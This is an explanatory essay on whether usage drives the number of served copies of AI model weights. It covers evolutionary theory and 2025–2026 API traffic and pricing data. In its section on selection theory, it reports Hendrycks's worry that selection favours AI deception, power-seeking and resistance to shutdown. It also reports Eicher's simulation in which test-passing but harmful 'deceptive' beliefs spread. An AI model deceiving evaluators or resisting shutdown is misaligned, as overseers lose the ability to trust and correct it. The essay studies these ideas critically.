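# How demand for running AI models decides how many copies of their weights are served

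## What it means for a model to be copied because it is used

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and the developer saves them in a file. For the model to answer questions, a company has to load the weights into the memory of specialised chips in a data centre, and one set of chips can serve only a limited number of people at a time. If the model becomes popular, the company loads the same file on more machines. When demand falls, or the developer replaces the model with a newer one, the company clears the weights from memory and uses the chips for something else.

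Some researchers who write about the risks of AI see this as a form of natural selection, in which models that do well in use multiply, models that do badly dwindle, and the traits of the successful ones become more common. However, employees of the operating company, or software they set up, decide how many copies to run; the models do not copy themselves. Whether anything like natural selection takes place therefore depends on the human and commercial decisions that connect a model's good answers to extra copies in a data centre.

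### One file, hundreds of copies, millions of conversations

People speak loosely of "the number of copies" of a model, and the phrase can mean three quite different quantities. The weight file is the stored set of numbers for one version of one model. A loaded copy, or replica, is that file held in the memory of one or more chips and ready to answer requests. An instance is a single run of the model, such as one conversation or one agent task, meaning a job of many steps that the model carries out with software tools. (Cloud engineers often say "instance" when they mean a loaded copy. Here it always means the run.)

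A hypothetical commercial model might have one master weight file, 300 loaded copies and five million conversations a day. The developer needs only one master file, and the number of backups it keeps doesn't depend on the model's popularity. Conversations run into the millions because each is short and one loaded copy handles many at once. The operator needs enough loaded copies for the busiest moment, so their number depends on peak traffic and how much of it one copy can handle.

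Conversations are also counted per day, while loaded copies are counted at a given moment, and the two numbers don't always rise and fall together. If users switch from short questions to long programming jobs, the operator may need more copies for fewer conversations.

Of the three, the number of loaded copies is the one that can rise because people use a model more. A new conversation runs on weights already in memory, so it doesn't copy them. Stored files also multiply with demand if the model is open-weight, because anyone may download and run it. Even then, downloads are a poor measure of use, since one downloaded file may supply a thousand loaded copies or never be run.

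### Replicator and interactor

Evolutionary theory distinguishes the thing that is copied from the thing that interacts with its environment. The biologist Richard Dawkins wanted a term for the thing copied that was wider than "gene" and chose "replicator", which he defined in 1982 as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The definition doesn't specify who or what does the copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives the example of a photocopier, whose users care about the page even though the machine does all the work. Genes also depend on elaborate molecular machinery to replicate. A model's weight file is a replicator by the same definition, even though the operator's loading software does the copying.

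Dawkins gave replicators three properties: longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. Longevity belongs to the pattern rather than to any physical copy, so it doesn't matter that a loaded copy of a model may last only an afternoon. Fidelity is close to perfect for computer files. Demand could affect fecundity, the rate at which new copies appear. Dawkins also thought of a gene as "all replicas of a particular bit of DNA, distributed throughout the world". People use roughly the same idea when they call one AI model more widespread than another, since they are counting all the loaded copies of its file, on anyone's machines.

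The philosopher David Hull noticed in 1980 that Dawkins's replicators had two roles, producing copies and influencing how well those copies survived. Hull kept "replicator" for the first role and called whatever fills the second an "interactor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) describes Hull's interactor as something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. A swift deer that escapes a wolf is an interactor, and its genes are replicators. Hull defined selection as the process in which interactors die out or proliferate at different rates, causing their replicators to persist at different rates.

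In the obvious mapping to AI models, the weight file is the replicator and the running instance is the interactor. An instance may fix a user's bug or make it worse, and the user may or may not come back, but the weights stay the same either way.

The analogy is imperfect because a deer that escapes the wolf goes on to have fawns, whereas an instance ends whether it does its job well or badly. Only the user's opinion carries over, and it is usually an opinion of a product, which includes the model, its price, its speed, its interface and the vendor's instructions to it. Hull's cohesive whole could be that product, or even a subscription that covers several models. Biologists accept interactors at many levels, from the gene to the group, so this does not break the analogy, but a growing subscription business is weak evidence about any one weight file.

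The 2017 revision of the entry on units of selection describes an older distinction of Dawkins's that fits AI models better than it fits most of biology. DNA in a chicken's egg is a "germ-line" replicator, the potential ancestor of an endless line of copies, while DNA in the chicken's wing is a "dead end". A model's stored master file is like the DNA in the egg, and its loaded copies are like the DNA in the wing. An operator who wants fifty more copies will ordinarily read them from storage, and a loaded copy leaves no descendants when the operator clears it. A model with no loaded copies is therefore not extinct, because anyone who still holds the file can load it again.

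Dawkins also distinguished "active" replicators, which have some influence on their own chance of being copied, from "passive" ones, which have none. A weight file that nobody runs is passive. The evolutionary claim about AI is in effect that the files in service are active to an important degree, because what the weights lead instances to do changes how many copies the operators load.

Even if that is true, the change it brings is limited. The Stanford entry contrasts the peppered moth with Darwin's finches. When soot darkened the trees, dark moths became more common, but they had existed all along. The finches' beaks took on shapes outside the range of the ancestral population. Loading more copies of a good model is like the moth case, because it changes the mix of models in service but gives no model a new ability. New abilities come from training new weight files, which is a separate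 decision made by different people on a slower timetable.

### The claim and its sources

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the evolutionary view. Hendrycks worries about "the features that will be copied the most" because he expects them to include deception, power-seeking and resistance to being switched off. His argument rests on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and different variants propagate at different rates. Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness as its degree of propagation and compares it to a product's success, since products in greater demand spread further and faster. His favourite example is the web browser. Users abandoned Internet Explorer and downloaded Chrome, and Microsoft shifted its attention to Edge, which runs on the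 same underlying technology as Chrome.

That illustration contains two processes. Chrome spread because more people installed identical copies of it. It also spread because a rival company imitated its design. Hendrycks counts both as propagation, and he counts later models that reuse an earlier one's architecture or training data as well. The broad definition suits his purpose, which is to predict what AI systems will be like after many generations. It also means that his thesis could hold even if usage had no effect on loaded copies, provided that developers imitated whatever sold well. He argues from general conditions and analogies and does not measure how far copying follows demand. In his view the conditions guarantee that some selection takes place, and the open question is how intense it is. (He also sees little use in separating natural selection from selection by human choice, an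 easy point to dispute when people do all the copying.)

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) compares training, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce errors, to the development of a single organism. The choices of developers, consumers and regulators then affect which models people use, ban or copy, much as evolutionary forces determine which organisms survive and replicate. But the paper considers training the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, and says that replacing models based on their performance after release "could become more relevant in future". It also identifies the intensity of selection as the quantity one would want to know, which for AI includes how quickly users adopt and discard models and how quickly developers produce and replace them.

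Vallinder and Hughes had populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents play a cooperation game over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. The Claude populations kept cooperating at rates of about 80 to 90 per cent, while cooperation among the GPT-4 agents began near 70 per cent and fell. The experiment has been presented as a case of evolution among AI agents, but it does not show models being copied because they are used. The agents passed on strategies, and the experiment did not involve how many copies of each model's weights anyone ran.

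A newer paper, *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026), assumes a link between use and reproduction. It simulates populations of models, each made up of "beliefs". Every belief has an alignment signal, which is how good it looks on a test, and a true value, which is how good it is for the world. Models with higher test scores contribute more to the next generation. In one set of runs, 10 per cent of the beliefs available at the start were deceptive, meaning they looked good on the test but were bad for the world. In the final population, about 32 per cent of beliefs were deceptive.

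Eicher justifies the set-up by saying that high-scoring models attract more usage and therefore gain more "downstream descendants", but cites no evidence for either claim. These descendants are successor models, made by fine-tuning or by reusing data and architecture, not loaded copies of the same model. The simulation cannot test the premise, but it does show how much depends on it. Eicher makes a model's chance of reproducing proportional to e^(βF), where F is its test score and β, the selection pressure, sets how much the score counts. If one model scores 0.1 higher than another, its chance of reproducing is e^(0.1β) times as high. That is about 11 per cent higher at β = 1 and four and a half times as high at β = 15, both within the range that Eicher ran. The simulation does not indicate which value is nearer to the market for AI models.

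### From a good answer to another copy

Good performance by a model's instances leads to more copies of its weights only if that performance raises demand, the demand becomes traffic, operators load more copies to handle the traffic, and the developer keeps the model in service long enough for this to happen.

Performance affects demand through users' choices, and users may stay with a worse model because it is cheaper, because their company has approved it, or because an app selects it by default. Demand becomes traffic only when the seller accepts it. Developers set prices and usage limits, and a customer who reaches a limit adds no more traffic. More traffic normally leads to more loaded copies through autoscaling, software that adds or removes copies as requests rise and fall, but adding copies requires free chips. The developer's management can retire a model at any level of traffic.

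If each of the three steps from a model's quality to its loaded copies passes on half of any proportional change, a model that is 10 per cent better gets 5 per cent more demand, 2.5 per cent more traffic and 1.25 per cent more copies. If each step instead amplifies the change, a small lead in quality becomes a larger lead in copies. Evolutionary theory does not settle which of these cases holds.

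### Shares, averages and a worked example

The arithmetic of differential copying is simple. Let nᵢ be the number of loaded copies of model i at the start of a period and nᵢ′ the number at the end. The model's fitness over the period is wᵢ = nᵢ′ / nᵢ. If pᵢ is its share of all loaded copies at the start, and w̄ is the average fitness weighted by those shares, then its share at the end is

pᵢ′ = pᵢ · wᵢ / w̄

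This is the discrete form of the replicator equation. The continuous form is dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where pᵢ is model i's share of all copies, rᵢ is the growth rate of its copies, and r̄ is the average growth rate. A model gains share only by growing faster than the average, so when the total number of copies is growing quickly, an operator can add copies of a model every month while the model's share shrinks.

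The Price equation, which George Price derived in 1970, carries this over from shares to traits. Let zᵢ be some measurable trait of model i, such as its score on a benchmark, and z̄ the average across all loaded copies. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

The first term is the effect of selection, which raises the average score if copies with higher scores multiply faster. The second, the transmission term, measures how much the trait changes between an original and its copies. In biology the trait usually changes, because offspring differ from their parents. Identical copies of a weight file have the same trait as the original, so Δz is zero for every model and the second term is zero. That is no longer true if a host compresses the weights to save memory, or if the developer changes the file behind an unchanged product name.

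Suppose two models, A and B, start with 100 loaded copies each.

| | Model A | Model B | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark score | 60 | 50 | |
| Copies at start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Copies at end | 150 | 90 | 240 |
| Fitness | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Share at start | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Share at end | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

The average score across copies rises from 55 to 0.625 × 60 + 0.375 × 50 = 56.25, a gain of 1.25 points. The Price equation gives the same answer. The average of fitness times score is (1.5 × 60 + 0.9 × 50) / 2 = 67.5, and the product of the two averages is 1.2 × 55 = 66, so the covariance is 1.5. Dividing this by the average fitness of 1.2 gives 1.25.

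Neither model improved. If the fitness values stayed the same, the ratio of A's copies to B's would grow by a factor of 5/3 each period, and A's share would pass 73 per cent after two periods and 82 per cent after three. The average score would approach 60 but never exceed it. Only a new weight file could raise it above 60, but a file released midway through a period has no starting count and therefore no fitness. This is a serious gap in the accounting because developers release new models every few months.

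The Price equation is also an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers, whatever produced them. Hendrycks, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, sets a stricter condition for natural selection, that the trait and the copying must vary together partly because the trait causes the copying. The table cannot show this causal link. If A's developer had halved its price during the period, and customers had switched for that reason alone, every figure would be the same, but the ten-point lead on the benchmark would have caused none of the extra copying.

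## A year of API traffic in 2025: do better models get used more?

Usage records from 2025 can show better than an invented table whether a higher score brings a model more use. They suggest a strong effect when a developer released a better version of a model that people already used, with much of the old version's traffic moving to the new one within weeks. The effect was much weaker between rival developers, where benchmark scores were a poor guide to which model people would choose.

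The records come from the API market. An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software send text to a model and receive an answer, usually for a price per token. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word on average. OpenRouter, a gateway in this market, passes its customers' requests on to hundreds of models run by many different companies. Customers can switch models with very little work, so if quality drives demand anywhere, it should do so here.

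### Two sets of records

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, scraped OpenRouter's public web pages and older copies in the Internet Archive. For each model, the pages listed daily tokens, the price and speed of every host (a company that runs the model and sells access to it), and the apps that used it most. The usage analysis starts in January 2025, when the daily series becomes complete. The economists measured quality with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index combines eight benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and programming. Only 48.9 per cent of the models on OpenRouter had a score, but those models handled 87.2 per cent of the tokens.

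To study how individual firms divide their work between models, which public web pages don't show, Demirer and colleagues used records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The records give each firm's daily tokens for each model from July 2023 to June 2025. They are of little help in studying competition between developers, because Azure offered a narrow selection of models and only OpenAI's were widely used there.

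*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses logs from the gateway OpenRouter. Most of the researchers work at OpenRouter, and the lead author works at the venture capital firm a16z. The logs cover more than 100 trillion tokens, and most of the analysis runs from November 2024 to November 2025. They record each request's model, time and token counts, but not its text. They also identify accounts, so the researchers could check which ones returned to a model.

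Both studies describe OpenRouter's traffic, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Neither covers people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps, and OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young firms and programmers. OpenRouter is also a small part of the API market. Azure handled about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025 alone, roughly as many as OpenRouter did in the whole year.

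### Leaders that last a few months

The most-used model on OpenRouter typically held first place for only a few months. Demirer and colleagues traced the ten leading models of December 2025 back through the year. Together they had about 60 per cent of all tokens in December, about 30 per cent in September, and 20 per cent four months before the study appeared. In February they had none, because none of them had come out yet. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model from Google, was among the leaders early in the year and had a negligible share by the end.

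The lead also passed between companies. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reached 50 per cent of tokens early in 2025. Google rose to just above 40 per cent by the middle of the year. From late August, Elon Musk's AI company xAI took a large share from both with its programming model Grok Code Fast 1.

A model could lose share while its traffic grew, because total traffic was rising so fast. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same web pages, put OpenRouter's daily volume at around 50 billion tokens in January 2025 and over 250 billion in April. A model that tripled its traffic over those months would still have lost about two fifths of its share, and its hosts might well have been loading more copies of it every week.

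The typical answer got better over the year, probably more because developers released new models than because customers favoured the better of the old ones. Customers choosing among February's models could not have picked leading models that were released later.

### Most traffic stays below the frontier

Customers as a group moved to better models during 2025. Demirer and colleagues weighted each model's index score by its tokens, on a scale where the best models of December 2025 scored just over 0.7. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January and from one scoring 0.44 at the end of the year. Even the 90th percentile was only about 0.6, so most tokens came from models that scored well below the best available.

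Part of the rise in the median came from growth in programming, where people use high-scoring models, rather than from anyone changing models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from roughly 11 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens early in the year to over 50 per cent in late 2025. In November and early December, the average score of tokens used for programming was 0.51. If all other tokens averaged 0.40, the growth of programming alone would have raised the overall average by 0.39 × 0.11, or about 0.04. The median rose by 0.14. Comparing an average with a median is only a rough check, but it suggests that most of the increase came from people moving to better models for the same kind of work.

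The quality people wanted depended heavily on the type of work. The average score was 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens (the text sent to the model) for search engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. Legal work, where mistakes can be costly, went to models priced at $0.16. No single model led in every category. A better general score matters much more to a programmer whose software must run than to someone translating product descriptions that the old model already translated well enough.

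Prices of open-weight and closed models support the same point. Demirer and colleagues regressed the logarithm of a model's price on its index score, its openness and other features. Being open lowered the log price by about 2, a discount of roughly 87 per cent (1 − e^(−2)). Other versions of the regression give discounts between 85 and 91 per cent. If the index captured everything customers care about, open models should have taken most of the market.

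Open models took a minority of the traffic in 2025. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the open share stayed below 30 per cent, but their weekly series rises from about 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August before falling back to 25 per cent in December. Aubakirova and colleagues estimate the share at about a third in late 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss real differences in ability, or that customers may value open models less because of weaker reputations, privacy worries and thinner customer support. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Since 2025, open models have overtaken closed ones in tokens on OpenRouter.

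### Where a new model's traffic comes from

A new model's usage can come from the developer's older models, from rival models, or from work that people previously did without AI. The source affects how many copies of each model are served, because only in the first two cases does the new model directly take usage from another. Demirer and colleagues plotted the daily tokens of each successful new model for about 20 days before and after its release, alongside those of the five most popular models at the time. For Azure, they tracked the share of firms using each model instead of daily tokens.

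| New model | Released | Effect on other leading models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (Azure) | May 2024 | Share of firms using the two most popular older models fell steeply |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | No visible losses; total tokens grew along with its use |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one; GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely moved |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March–April 2025 | No break at release; DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing as it gained |
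| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained, but kept substantial use |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | No visible change in any other leading model |

Customers' move from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 is the cleanest evidence in either study that better weights attract traffic. Anthropic launched the two at almost identical prices, and customers kept the same seller and interface, so the main change was the model. Some of the traffic may still have moved because coding apps changed their default model, or because OpenRouter redirected users of a withdrawn model to its successor. Demirer and colleagues have to assume that this redirection did not happen.

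But the new Sonnets mostly took traffic from the old ones. When Claude 3.7 was released, the exchange was nearly one-for-one, so in its first weeks the release did little to raise Anthropic's total traffic, but it changed which of Anthropic's model weights that traffic ran on.

Grok Code Fast 1 grew faster than any of the others, but it is much weaker evidence about quality. xAI subsidised its price and made deals with coding apps, and Roo Code, one of OpenRouter's largest customers, offered it free. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their comparison of programming traffic because of the giveaway. Customers may have liked the model too, but people will use a decent model heavily when it is free.

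Demirer and colleagues conclude that Grok expanded the market, since its rivals' token counts stayed on their previous trends. That is a reasonable reading, but a 20-day window misses customers who take two months to switch. Also, in a market growing this fast, a rival can lose new business without its token count falling, as may have happened to DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived.

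If Grok did expand the market, its rivals lost share without losing traffic, and their hosts had no reason to remove a single copy.

### Who stays

Fradkin studied three models released in early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of each jumped at once and steadied within a few weeks. Slower growth could follow, much of it in line with OpenRouter's overall growth. Google had no earlier model with state-of-the-art scores, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was adopted about as fast as the others, so a developer's past reputation did not hold adoption back for long.

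Total usage can stay steady even while many users come and go. To track this turnover, Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users into cohorts by the month they started using it, then measured what fraction of each cohort was active in each later month. A user who skips a month and then returns counts as active again, so the fraction can rise as well as fall.

Most cohorts shrank fast, and the exceptions tended to be early ones. About 40 per cent of the people who started on Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or on Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in month five, far more than in later cohorts. The pattern was more extreme for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, whose users from its launch month, July 2024, stayed while every later group dwindled. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never had a loyal cohort. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a month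 or two later, apparently after trying the alternatives. For comparison, Tunguz (2026), in *the ai colander*, assumes that business software keeps roughly 90 per cent of its customers over the same five months, and calls that an aggressive assumption.

Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the loyal cohorts to a "Glass Slipper" effect. Some customers have a task that no existing model can do. They adopt the first model that can do it, build their software around it, and don't switch when a slightly better model comes out six months later. Customers who adopt the model later have less reason to stay, since by then several models can do the same job.

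I think there's a simpler story that fits the same curves.

People who sign up in a model's first weeks have often been waiting for something like it and have work ready for it, while more of those who arrive later are just looking around. Retention curves can't show which of the two explanations is right. Either way, something besides the weights affects retention, because the July and September users of GPT-4o mini were, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, using the same model. The data end in November 2025, so few if any later cohorts of Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a fifth month, and the comparison with them covers only their first few months.

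Retention measures how many users stay, but the number of copies operators load depends on how many tokens they have to handle. Gemini 2.0 Flash had poor retention in every cohort, yet in Aubakirova and colleagues' data it handled about two thirds as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most-used models of the year. A cheap model can get its traffic from temporary users for months, though by December that traffic had gone elsewhere.

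In the Azure records, more than 75 per cent of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2023, and slightly more than half still did by mid-2025. Most firms that used several models in June 2025 sent over 90 per cent of their tokens to one, though a substantial minority sent at least 15 per cent to a second. Demirer and colleagues take this to mean that firms were mostly trying out the other models. Fradkin found more mixing in apps on OpenRouter, where the coding tools Cline and Roo Code both sent large volumes to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. But an app combines the choices of thousands of users, each of whom may strongly prefer one model.

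If most firms behave this way, each firm's demand responds to quality in jumps. A model slightly better than the firm's current one gets only a few test requests, but once the firm decides to switch, the new model gets nearly all of its traffic. Across thousands of firms the jumps average out to a smooth curve, but a host with a few very large customers could lose most of its traffic for one model within a week.

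### What a benchmark score leaves out

In April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and, without its extended reasoning mode, scored 60.4 per cent on the Aider test of programming in several languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 per cent. Yet Claude had much more traffic and was the most popular model in both Cline and Roo Code. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had better "vibes" for coding, meaning qualities that programmers notice but tests don't measure, or that users may have stayed because of the brand or because it fit particular coding tools better. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because the data end in mid-April and cover only a few weeks in which Google limited use of the first version, so they can't show which model customers would have chosen without the limits.

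Fit to the task is the most plausible of these explanations. A benchmark index averages many skills, but a customer buys a model for one or two of them. Anthropic's models led in programming from Claude 3.5 through 4.5, until Grok Code Fast 1 took over. Google's models led in just over half of the categories by the end of 2025. Users of SillyTavern, a chat app popular for role-play, mostly chose DeepSeek and Claude, while Shapes Inc, another chat app, ran mainly on two small, cheap models.

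Speed matters too. Several hosts run the same open-weight models, and their speeds differ widely. In 14 per cent of cases, a host took more than five times as long to start answering as the fastest host of the same model. Demirer and colleagues found that slower hosts got less traffic. In their preferred estimate, a 10 per cent longer wait goes with about 1.3 per cent fewer tokens. Benchmark scores can't account for this difference, because every host of a model runs the same weights.

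Habit is harder to measure. In MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, the organisers of an economics workshop say they were surprised that older models kept so many users when OpenRouter makes switching so easy. They suggest that testing a new model may take more work than it seems to, since a firm has to check that nothing breaks, or that firms have built their software around one model's quirks. The old model may also be better at some jobs. Older models also have a large share of traffic in newer data. In a sample of requests for open-weight models in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), the older DeepSeek V3 and R1, which the study counts together, had 32 per cent of the traffic and the newer V3.2 had 25 per cent.

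Finally, routing software and app developers, not users, make some of the choices in these records. An OpenRouter customer can name a host or let OpenRouter's routing software pick one by price and other attributes. Customers can also list fallback models for when their preferred one is unavailable. In an app, the developer chooses the default model. Demirer and colleagues warn that some of the sensitivity to price in their data may come from the router rather than the customers, and the same must be true of sensitivity to speed.

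## The GPT-5.6 discounts of 2026: what price does to traffic

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI sharply cut the prices of two models but kept a third, released on the same day, at full price. Within three weeks, traffic to the two discounted models had multiplied, while traffic to the third had barely changed. Developers of closed models seldom change their prices. In the 2025 records, Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a closed model at a given host changed in only 1.8 per cent of weeks, and that a new version usually cost about the same as the one it replaced. With so few price changes to study, it is hard to know how much a model's price affects its traffic.

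### Three models with one launch date

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes. Sol is the most capable, Terra is the mid-range model, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI launched all three on 9 July 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes their launch prices on his blog.

From 27 July to 14 August, customers of the gateway OpenRouter paid half price for Terra and Luna. On 30 July OpenAI also lowered its own list prices, by 80 per cent for Luna and 20 per cent for Terra. The half-price offer then applied to the new prices, so for its last 16 days Luna cost 90 per cent less than at launch and Terra 60 per cent less. Sol stayed at its launch price until 17 August, when its own half-price offer began. The table gives the resulting prices on OpenRouter, in dollars per million input tokens and per million output tokens.

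| Dates | Luna | Terra | Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9–26 July | $1 / $6 | $2.50 / $15 | $5 / $30 |
| 27–29 July | $0.50 / $3 | $1.25 / $7.50 | $5 / $30 |
| 30 July–14 August | $0.10 / $0.60 | $1 / $6 | $5 / $30 |
| 15–16 August | $0.20 / $1.20 | $2 / $12 | $5 / $30 |
| 17–20 August | $0.20 / $1.20 | $2 / $12 | $2.50 / $15 |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the list-price cuts to cheaper serving. Under human direction, Sol had rewritten some of the low-level software that runs on the chips, which helped to lower the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent, and had run experiments that made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. These two gains are much too small to explain an 80 per cent cut, though OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* also points to competition. Cheap open-weight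 models from China had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices, and OpenAI made its cut only three weeks after launch, though such cuts often take months.

For an experiment on demand, OpenAI's motive matters less than the fact that customers saw the same product at a lower price. Vercel, which runs a rival gateway, said in its *AI Gateway* notice that the model identifiers stayed the same, so existing requests got the new rates. Unchanged identifiers don't prove that OpenAI left the weights alone, but nothing in its announcement suggests a new version.

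### How much the traffic grew

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, a post of 25 August 2026, compares average daily tokens during the discounts with the average for 8 to 26 July. Luna's rose to 13.8 times its earlier level and Terra's to 5.6 times. Sol's rose from 71.2 billion to 79.1 billion, or 1.11 times its earlier level. Sol came from the same company, launched on the same day and kept its price, so its growth is a rough guide to how Terra and Luna would have grown without a discount.

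Together, Terra and Luna rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent of all OpenRouter tokens. Competitors lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from outside the company. (The losses add up to slightly more than the 7.1-point gain because of rounding.) By contrast, the Claude Sonnet releases of 2025 mostly took traffic from older Sonnets.

Most rivals lost share without losing traffic, as may also have happened with Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025. Rivals' combined share fell from 92.9 to 87.6 per cent, but growth of 6 per cent in OpenRouter's total volume would be enough to keep their combined traffic level. OpenRouter reports that token counts rose for most of the large developers, with Anthropic the exception.

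### Turning the jump into an elasticity

Economists describe how strongly demand responds to price with the price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. For changes as large as these, the usual method is to compare logarithms. If Q₀ and Q₁ are the quantities before and after, and P₀ and P₁ the prices, the elasticity is

ε = ln(Q₁/Q₀) / −ln(P₁/P₀)

The elasticity for Luna is ln(13.8) / −ln(0.10) = 2.625 / 2.303, or about 1.14. For Terra it is ln(5.6) / −ln(0.40) = 1.723 / 0.916, or about 1.88. Some of the growth would have happened without the discounts. If Sol is a fair guide to that growth, dividing each quantity ratio by Sol's 1.11 removes it and lowers the elasticities to 1.09 for Luna and 1.77 for Terra.

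These figures assume the deeper discount applied throughout the offer, but the first three days were only at half price. If each model's elasticity was constant and each day's traffic depended only on that day's price, elasticities of about 1.16 for Luna and 1.83 for Terra reproduce the reported averages after the correction for Sol. The change from these figures is small compared with the other uncertainties.

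OpenRouter's comparison period starts on 8 July, a day before the launch. If OpenRouter counted that day as zero, all three baselines are about 5 per cent too low. Dividing by Sol's figure also cancels out this error.

At an elasticity of one, a price cut leaves the seller's revenue unchanged. With the Sol correction, Luna's tokens grew about 12.4 times at a tenth of the price, so spending on Luna rose by only about 24 per cent. Spending on Terra roughly doubled. The Jevons paradox requires an elasticity above one. It is named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. In AI, the equivalent would be cheaper tokens leading companies to use more computing power in total.

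The threshold is much lower for loaded copies. If OpenAI pays for a discount out of its profit, each copy handles as many tokens as before, so any growth in traffic requires more copies, even at an elasticity of 0.3. The threshold is one when the price falls because serving has become more efficient by the same proportion. Each copy then handles more tokens, so the operator needs extra copies only if traffic grows faster than efficiency. The GPT-5.6 cuts were probably a mixture, since half of the discounted price came from a temporary offer unrelated to efficiency.

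Demand for Terra responded more strongly than demand for Luna, although Terra's price fell less. One likely reason is that the two models competed with each other. From 30 July Terra cost $1 and $6, the same as Luna at launch, so customers who had budgeted for Luna could get the better model for the same money. Luna's price cut must also have kept some customers from switching to Terra. Because both prices fell at once, neither figure measures the effect of cutting that model's price alone.

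### Earlier estimates

Demirer and colleagues estimated elasticities from ordinary price movements in 2025. They could use only open-weight models, because several hosts sell the same open model at different prices, whereas nearly every seller of a closed model charges what its developer charges. They fitted this equation to 32,539 daily observations:

ln Qᵢₘₜ = β ln Pᵢₘₜ + controls + γₜₘ + δᵢₘ + error

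Here Q is the number of tokens that host i served of model m on day t, P is its price, and the controls are speed, waiting time and the length of text the host accepts. The constant γ, which is separate for each model on each day, accounts for anything that changed demand for that model at all its hosts, such as a rival's release. The constant δ, which is separate for each pairing of host and model, accounts for lasting differences such as a host's reputation. The regression therefore tests whether a host gets more of a model's traffic on days when its price is low relative to the other hosts.

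With only a constant for each date, the estimated elasticity is 0.55. This is too low because better models tend to cost more and get used more, which hides the effect of price. Adding a constant for each model raises the estimate to 1.08, and the full equation gives 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5.

Even an elasticity of 1.11 probably overstates how much a general fall in prices would raise total use. When a customer moves from one host of DeepSeek V3 to a cheaper one, the second host gains the traffic the first loses. Total demand for DeepSeek V3 doesn't change, and the total number of loaded copies stays roughly the same. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to hold in the short run. They leave open whether it holds over longer periods, because firms take time to decide how much to use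 AI, and usage has grown enormously while prices have fallen from year to year.

In a student thesis at New York University's Stern School of Business, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) tried to estimate demand for whole models, including closed ones. The data cover 53 models over 27 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices hardly changed, and changes over time within a model made up about 0.02 per cent of all the variation in price. Lisk therefore grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers and used the average price of each group, weighted by tokens. This average can fall when customers shift to a cheaper model in the group, even if no model's own price changes. To isolate price changes that did not come from demand, Lisk used features of the competition, such as the number and test scores of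 rival models.

The thesis finds an average elasticity of 0.78. This depends on how much AI use it assumes takes place outside OpenRouter, which the data don't cover. The main estimate assumes that use outside OpenRouter equals use on it. Assuming half as much outside use gives 1.10, and assuming one and a half times as much gives 1.21. With twice as much, the model breaks down and demand appears to rise with price.

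The evidence on where customers go is stronger. When the price of one group rises by 10 per cent, demand rises by about 1.3 per cent for other groups of the same kind, closed or open, and by less than 0.1 per cent for groups of the other kind. This suggests that Terra and Luna should have taken most of their traffic from other closed models. OpenRouter pools all competitors into one figure, so its data can't confirm this, though Anthropic's decline during the offer is consistent with it.

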